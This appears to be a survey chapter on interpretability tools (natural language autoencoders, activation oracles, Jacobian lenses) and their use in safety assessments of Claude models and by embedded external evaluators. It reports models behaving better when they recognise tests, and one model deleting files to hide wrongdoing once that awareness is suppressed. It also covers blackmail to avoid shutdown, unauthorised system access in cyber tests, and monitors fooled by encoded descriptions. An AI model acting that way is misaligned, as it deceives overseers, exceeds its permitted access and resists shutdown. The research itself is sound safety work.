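*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) described the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer that Anthropic had already used on its newest models. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, called the target. The first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. An NLA therefore resembles an SAE with English text in the middle instead of a list of latents. Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle-consistent activation oracles*.

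Unmodified copies of the target write nonsense when given an activation, so training starts with imitation. Researchers cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. For the open models, the second stage then repeats three steps:

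1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, h.
2. The reconstructor turns each description z into an estimate, AR(z). The smaller the squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖², the higher the reward for that description.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those with high rewards, and ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to h.

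As with SAEs, researchers report the explained variance. They divide the NLA's average error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. Errors of 0.15 and 0.50, for example, give 0.7. The explained variance was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the imitation stage and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs.

### Why a false description can score well

The reward depends on the activation, not on whether the description is true. Suppose a text concerns Korea's Joseon dynasty without naming any king, and the verbalizer writes that it mentions King Jungjong. From that name, the reconstructor can infer the country, the period and the kind of text, which may be most of what the activation contains. In that case, the invented king does not lower the reward, and could even raise it if the rest of the description is vague. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify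 Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point that a sentence can hold enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule this out. A verbalizer could always write "honest" where it should write "deceptive", and the reverse, and the reconstructor could swap the words back before making its estimate. The scores would not change, but the descriptions would badly mislead readers. Fraser-Taliente's group looked for private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the NLAs weren't relying much on exact wording. But a consistent swap of meanings might survive such changes.

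*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which Claude's summaries were replaced with entirely implausible statements before an NLA was trained on Qwen2.5-7B. This NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The descriptions from ordinary NLAs may therefore be plausible more because of the summaries used at the start than because of the reward.

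Other evidence suggests that the score depends mainly on the gist. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports an audit of a released NLA for the same Qwen model. Researchers changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and even at the lowest threshold they used, only 4.2 per cent of the changes affected the reconstruction. They treat this as a lower bound because their test could miss small effects.

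Some false claims in NLA descriptions are easy to catch by checking the prompt. For a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check descriptions against the original texts, they found false claims at what they call "a substantial rate". Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text's subject. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

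All these checks test claims about the input, which an investigator could read anyway. An NLA is most useful for claims about what a model suspects or plans, but the investigator has no text to check those against.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and independent checks

The first tests used five tasks where researchers could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. On three Claude models, descriptions became more informative as training went on, though for Opus 4.6 the score on one classification task rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. The results are useful for comparing stages of training, but they don't show that NLAs reveal anything hidden, because a language model that simply read the input would probably do well on all five tasks.

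The case studies on Opus 4.6 come closer to that. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began and before the prompt reached the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong corroboration, because they could easily have found none.

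In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent influences an output, supported this account: a latent for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph does little to test the descriptions' mention of deception.

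Researchers can also edit a description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and descriptions at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. Strong enough steering eliminated "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time.

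Such steering might only promote the word "mouse", so a second experiment left the desired answer out of the edit. A system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) implied a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced a direction that increased odd answers more than a random direction did. The behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

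Both experiments are better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. The difference between a text about rewards and one about penalties could steer the model even if neither text accurately described its original activation.

Testing whether a model privately suspects it is being evaluated is harder still, since nobody can observe the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect it. Descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned testing more often on evaluations than in ordinary use, and more often when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic never increased such mentions and often reduced them. On 10 of the 16 evaluations compared with ordinary use, more than 5 per cent of transcripts showed signs of awareness, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion.

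These percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because one mention among 50 sampled tokens was enough to flag a transcript. If one description in 1,000 mentioned testing by mistake, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be flagged wrongly. In real coding sessions, the method flagged two transcripts out of 50 (4 per cent), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It also missed cases in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

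### What an auditor or monitor learns from the text

AI agents also investigated the model from Marks and co-workers' auditing game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This model exploits flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without an NLA found it less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

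The advantage depended on what the agents could search and which layer the NLA was trained on. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents did well without an NLA and gained nothing from having one. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the flaws in reward models that explained those habits. The verbalizer was also a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held information about the fictional study. The game shows that an NLA can help get this knowledge out of a model, but some of it may have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation.

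Denamganaï tested more directly whether descriptions help a reader tell truth from falsehood. He took conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, wrote a true account of each with the help of a language model, and made false versions by altering one or two claims. A judge then ranked the accounts using either the NLA's description or the conversation. Some accounts look true without any evidence, so he also measured how well the judge did with evidence from the wrong conversation. If the judge scores 0.4 with the wrong evidence and 0.55 with the right evidence, the gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.6, or 25 per cent.

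| Evidence given to the judge | Gain in picking the true account |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 92–100% |
| NLA description, Gemma | about 25% |
| NLA description, Qwen | 12% |
| Answer from an Activation Oracle | 19% |
| Logit lens (a list of likely words) | at most 7% |

The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen, as one would expect of a method trained to identify activations. Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the conversation couldn't settle. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Both models are far smaller than Opus 4.6, so the exact figures may not apply to it.

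*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Mossing also worked on the original method. The two researchers asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of people writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the texts themselves. The descriptions therefore brought out information that the model had but couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the texts alone, so repeating the test on such a capable model would require harder questions.

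Bazzani and Mossing also reduced fabrication by adding 50 training steps in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge can check only claims about the text, so it is unclear whether claims about the model's reasoning became more accurate too.

Every score improved during the first 100 steps of training. By step 500, descriptions had become less useful for identifying a book's period or the technique behind an answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found instead that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente's group had found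 a roughly constant rate of false claims on the Claude models, so the effect of training on made-up details seems to depend on the model or on how researchers measure it.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to asking for a single reconstruction. Suppose one description fits activations that are −1 or 1 equally often, while another fits activations that follow a bell curve with the same average and spread. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average error, so both descriptions get the same reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations a description could fit.

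### Decoders that answer questions

A verbalizer can instead learn to answer specific questions about an activation, as Pan and co-workers proposed in *LatentQA*. They generated conversations in which a system prompt gave the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate, along with questions and answers about the assistant's behaviour. The verbalizer receives the activations and a question, but not the system prompt, and learns to produce the answer.

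Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mixture of about a million examples. They added yes/no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and had the decoder predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it received. To insert an activation v at a placeholder token whose own activation is h, they compute

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

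which gives the inserted vector the same length as h.

This training does reward true answers, but only to questions whose answers researchers already know. The question itself can also help the decoder guess. If an investigator asks whether the target thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is an easy guess, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted had no such cue. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think the LatentQA data may even teach guessing, because many of its questions concern details that the activations probably don't contain. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This raised an Activation Oracle's score on their benchmark, adjusted for chance, from 0.244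 to 0.310. Further changes raised it to 0.435, but the oracle still often invented details.

### Telling reading from guessing

A decoder can answer correctly without extracting any information about the target model's reasoning. It might recover the input text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion, or it might rely on information from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) proposes a control for text inversion. Researchers train a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then have a language model answer the question from the reconstructed text. If the language model does as well as the decoder, the decoder's success isn't evidence that it used anything in the activations beyond the input text.

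Researchers can rule out prior knowledge by teaching the target model facts that the decoder has never seen. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them only a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva". Oracles trained on the original models had to name the person's favourite food or another attribute. Their accuracy was 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5 and about 14 per cent for the open models, where an untrained decoder scored about 5 per cent. In another test, which used models trained to conceal a secret word, the oracle recovered the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used internals. These rates are low, but the successes are good evidence that the oracles read the answers from the models' internals.

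An oracle can also perform worse when it shares the target model's training. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle built on top of a secret-keeping model very rarely recovered that model's own secret word.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported less encouraging results in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They gave Qwen 3 32B problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and collected 54 neutral phrases from its answers, such as "That means we only need to". They then gave an oracle the activations from the same phrase in both situations. The oracle's answers should often have differed if it was reading the model's state, but they were the same in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing fact. On subjects that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations, so those answers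 must have come from its own knowledge.

The team also asked oracles why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. About 10 per cent of the answers were correct and specific. After the team removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5 per cent remained.

Some failures may result from how the answers were scored. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a task about detecting flattery, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but the AUROC for the gap between its "Yes" and "No" logits was 0.83, so the logits contained information that the answers did not show. The 53 identical classifications could also hide differences in the logits too small to change the answer. Scoring less easily explains the oracle's failure to name the missing facts.

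Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question several times and trusting only answers that recur. On the secret-word task, 46.6 per cent of single answers were right. When at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened in 19.4 per cent of cases, the shared answer was right 94.3 per cent of the time. But repeating the question doesn't reveal errors that an oracle makes every time. In tests by Jakkli and colleagues, an oracle asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems kept giving "10" and "12", even when the right answer was −8369.

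### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses no second language model. Instead, it turns an activation into a ranked list of words with a fixed calculation. A transformer normally computes its logits by multiplying its final activation by a matrix, W_U. An older tool, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) replaces those layers with a linear map:

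J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The derivative measures how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t would change the final activation at token t′, where t′ is t or a later token. Researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to one prompt and keeps the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, "basketball" is a poor guess for the word after "Jordan" but a good guess for a later one.

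A linear map can't produce a fabricated explanation, but the list of words it produces can include irrelevant ones, and someone still has to interpret the list. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. The best evidence that the lens finds something the model uses comes from interventions on prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". In the middle layers, swapping out the lens direction that corresponds to France, the unstated country, changed the answer more effectively than swapping out the one that corresponds to Paris.

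*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, calls this kind of result compelling. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens averaged over only 25 prompts, although on some questions swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step. The review recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. A reader's comment on the review supports this with a test on Qwen2.5-7B that had criteria fixed in advance. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting when the model had silently followed a hint, and a method based on counting words in the transcript scored 0.690, but the difference was too small to meet the criteria. *J-Lens* reports that the logit lens did better than this lens in all 11 layers tested on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

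The Jacobian lens gives mostly uninterpretable words in roughly the first third of a model. *R-lens* shows that this is partly because errors build up as researchers calculate derivatives backwards through many layers, so the uninterpretable words don't prove that early layers contain nothing a model could put into words. The R-lens limits these errors by holding some nonlinear steps fixed, much as RelP does for neurons. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it found "Japan" at layer 2, whereas the Jacobian lens found it only at layer 14. In nearly every model tested, removing R-lens directions for such intermediate steps also reduced accuracy more than removing Jacobian lens directions.

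Ayonrinde and Lindsey corrected a second source of noise with the J++ lens, which they describe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026. The original average gives every token position equal weight, including positions with very noisy derivatives. Suppose strengthening an activation raises the score for "basketball" by 0.3 at nine positions, but the calculation gives −6 at a tenth. The average is −0.33, so the activation would count as evidence against the word. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate map for each cluster and combines the maps using learned weights, which mostly discard the noisy clusters. If the tenth position falls in a discarded cluster, the average is 0.3.

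The J++ lens also includes the R-lens correction and a filter for irrelevant words, but it is still a single linear map for each layer. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

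## Internal evidence in safety assessments of released models

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document that reports how the model did in safety tests. Most of the evidence in a system card comes from what the model wrote or did. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic began to add evidence from the model's activations.

Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. According to Fortune (2025), its output interrupted a test of political flattery with "I think you're testing me" and a request that the testers be honest about it. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Counting such remarks isn't enough to measure the problem, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

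### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), researchers first looked for latents that had become more active during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained an SAE on a middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one on texts that included honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. On the main set of honeypots, the latent whose activity had increased most was labeled "fake or suspicious content". They measured activity only on the prompts, so the latent can't have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

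They then chose 14 directions that might represent or support evaluation awareness:

- four latents that had grown during post-training, for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and AI safety
- six other latents, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream"
- four differences between activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario"

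They steered the model away from these directions at every token and repeated the tests. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested on more than 80 of the 100 main honeypots and never took a misaligned action, meaning one its developers wouldn't want. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention tests significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, with the highest rates at 8 to 9 per cent of prompts. For most directions, the rate was zero or between 1 and 5 per cent.

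As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE latents at the same strength. This reduced mentions of testing less than steering against the chosen latents did, and it produced no misaligned actions.

In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been sharing its company's techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the assistant could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model finished its routine tasks and deleted the files. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that the model had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

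The effect varied a lot between tests.

| Test | Mentions of testing, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main honeypots | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Without steering, the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions on about 11 per cent of the main honeypots and over 40 per cent of the research sabotage prompts. Sonnet 4.5 therefore did no worse than Sonnet 4 even with its evaluation awareness suppressed. Suppression had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes took misaligned actions on the main honeypots at a higher rate than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the model's behaviour had improved during training partly because it recognised tests and partly for other reasons.

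The researchers also tried suppression in longer conversations, where another AI model created the scenario and responded to Sonnet 4.5's actions. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine whose toxic runoff reached nearby villages. It normally called this a test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" latent suppressed, it kept maximising production after a clinic reported 47 poisoned patients. The strongest effects of suppression in such conversations were significantly larger than those of suppressing random latents.

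### Other explanations for the Sonnet 4.5 result

The random latents are good evidence that the misaligned actions didn't come from disturbance in general, but there were only ten of them. By the formula given earlier for random networks, a single direction that beats all ten controls has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. That none of the ten produced a misaligned action is more convincing than any single comparison. The controls also matched only the strength of the SAE latents, not the strengths of the four directions from paired prompts. They are therefore weaker evidence about the deleted files, which involved one of those four directions.

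Suppression might also have affected something besides evaluation awareness. For instance, a direction could combine recognition of tests with a disposition to behave ethically. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the latents don't seem to encode ethics.

This defence is weaker for the "fake or suspicious content" latent, which also makes the word "fraud" more likely. Many honeypots involve a cover-up, so suppressing this latent might make the model worse at detecting wrongdoing. One transcript counts against that explanation, because the model still detected the problem with the latent suppressed. It wrote that using a forbidden dataset would violate policy, then used it anyway.

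Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the deleted files example, the model never discussed the deletion, although it usually discusses such actions when it misbehaves without steering. The researchers set the steering strength by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't noticeably degrade the output.

They then tested whether the latents predict behaviour without steering. They took ten responses from the earlier version to each of the 100 main honeypots, because the final version mentioned tests too often for a useful comparison. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four latents that had grown in training predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly.

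The latents could still have considerable influence despite this weak prediction. A latent that was equally active on every honeypot couldn't predict which responses would go wrong, even if it prevented misaligned actions on all of them. But because the prediction is weak, the evidence for the latents' normal role comes mostly from the steering.

The 8 to 9 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed a scenario was real. It could be too high, because it is the highest result from 14 directions, or too low, because suppressing one direction may leave some evaluation awareness in place. The result also doesn't show that the model was strategically deceiving its testers. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

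### Internal readings in the 2026 system cards

In 2026, Anthropic made wider use of internal evidence in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which has sections on unspoken evaluation awareness, on suppressing it, and on unspoken awareness of being graded during training. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the card, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, internal analysis indicated that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. A companion page, *Section 4b*, describes a system that regularly sampled training transcripts and used SAE latents to look for deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

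There is no record of what the model suspected against which to check the 29 per cent figure. The best available supporting evidence comes from suppressing the representations and seeing whether behaviour changes. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview too, and deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in other recent models. This supports the claim that the representations affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that the percentage is accurate. The percentage also depends on how much internal activity is required for a transcript to be counted.

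Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. This claim is easier to check, because researchers know which transcripts came from which source. But the two sources may differ in format, as Smith and colleagues' harmful and harmless prompts did, and a classifier could use those differences even if the model doesn't represent "this is a test". Anthropic also reported that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

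Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. The transcripts are direct evidence of those actions. Anthropic also claims, based on interpretability evidence, that the model was aware the actions were transgressive as it took them. A latent for rule-breaking might be active because the model judges its own action to be wrong, or only because the text involves rules and permissions. Suppressing the latent would help to distinguish these explanations if they predicted different changes in what the model did next.

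The choice of latent matters too. In an experiment from May 2026, Anthropic researchers compared several latents related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model usually recognised the test and refused. Amplifying one of the latents made it resort to blackmail, but amplifying the others did not, although at least one of them had similar top examples and promoted similar words. An investigator who chose a latent based on its top examples and promoted words could easily have monitored the wrong one.

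Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can check this behavioural finding by marking the model's answers, without interpreting activations. The finding makes internal evidence more important, because the model's written reasoning may omit more of what led to an answer.

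Overall judgements of risk have also depended heavily on models' behaviour. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Why advanced models are harder to check

The most basic difficulty is the lack of ground truth. Researchers know why a model shows a behaviour they planted, but nobody has independent knowledge of why a model misbehaves spontaneously. Investigators sometimes find other evidence, such as when they traced Opus 4.6's replies in Russian to faulty training examples. A model's passing suspicion that it is being tested may leave no comparable evidence.

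Researchers can partly check what they read from the activations against the model's written reasoning. There is direct evidence that this check is getting weaker. Besides the result for Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that problems are harder to detect in the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than in that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

There is also strong evidence that models recognise tests, which affects tests of explanations as well as tests of behaviour. If researchers study a latent on honeypots that the model recognises, they may wrongly assume that the latent does the same thing in ordinary use. Anthropic withheld full results for three families of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was being tested. More realistic scenarios should help, though they will have to become more realistic as models get better at recognising tests.

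Advanced models may also use concepts that people have no ready name for. This is mostly conjecture, but some labels from the Sonnet 4.5 study fit it. One latent that researchers suppressed as part of evaluation awareness was labelled "Lessons or tests from fate or God". The latent that grew most on the financial crimes test was labelled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", but perhaps it responds to invented situations more generally. These odd labels could also be ordinary labelling errors, so they are weak evidence that the concepts themselves are unfamiliar.

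Researchers increasingly use other AI systems to check models. For Sonnet 4.5, AI systems wrote most of the labels, ran the longer audits and removed garbled transcripts. Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to compare the alignment section of its own system card with internal discussions, and the model called the section a fair summary.

How well AI systems do this kind of work depends on the task. In the May 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked three to five similar latents by how likely each was to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the latents' top examples, and 0.355 at best with more information. The test covered only ten groups of latents, but the model was close to chance when it had the kind of evidence that most labels are based on. Related models may also share blind spots, which would make their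 agreement less informative, but this ranking task doesn't test that.

Outsiders can't run experiments on most of these models because the developers don't release the weights. Independent researchers could reproduce parts of the work on the Jacobian lens with an open Qwen model. That supports the method but can't confirm claims about what Claude represents.

Finally, if a developer trains a model against an internal measure, the measure may become less trustworthy as evidence.

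### Anthropic's changed priorities

Anthropic has not reduced its use of interpretability despite these difficulties. In December 2026, Lindsey said that its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two main applications are monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic research on how models think and how training generalises, including work on describing models at levels other than their individual parts.

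One reason to examine models' internals is the concern that their written reasoning will reveal less. Another is a series of incidents during testing. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its tests. All these models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

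Lindsey argues that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of the context led to its decision. The effect of the context is easier to test, because researchers can change the context and rerun the model. There is no ground truth for checking claims about what the model was "thinking". Anthropic's shift resembles Google DeepMind's move to pragmatic interpretability a year earlier, but no benchmark score can confirm that an investigation found the right cause.

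### What outside evaluators may inspect and publish

Outsiders can't download these models, so independent checks depend on the access developers grant. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining only the finished model is inadequate, because some of the worst risks may arise inside a company before release and models may recognise the tests.

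On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms, under which six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

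METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Similar redactions in a report on model internals would leave readers with a conclusion they couldn't check.

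OpenAI followed with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ.

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain the limits of its work publicly.
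- **METR** is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. It can read raw written reasoning from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that it can't publish results on internal-only models.
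- **Goodfire** is analysing model internals to help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is the most closely related to internal evidence, but it isn't mainly a public check. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

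OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that assessors can't see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that few seem free to talk to staff. Apollo's evaluators, for example, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

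*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. For claims about a model's internals, useful detail would include the prompts, the controls, the steering strengths and any results that didn't fit the claim. Evaluators may find some of this hard to publish, because describing where a representation lies in a model can reveal something about the model's architecture, which is one of the categories Anthropic may redact.
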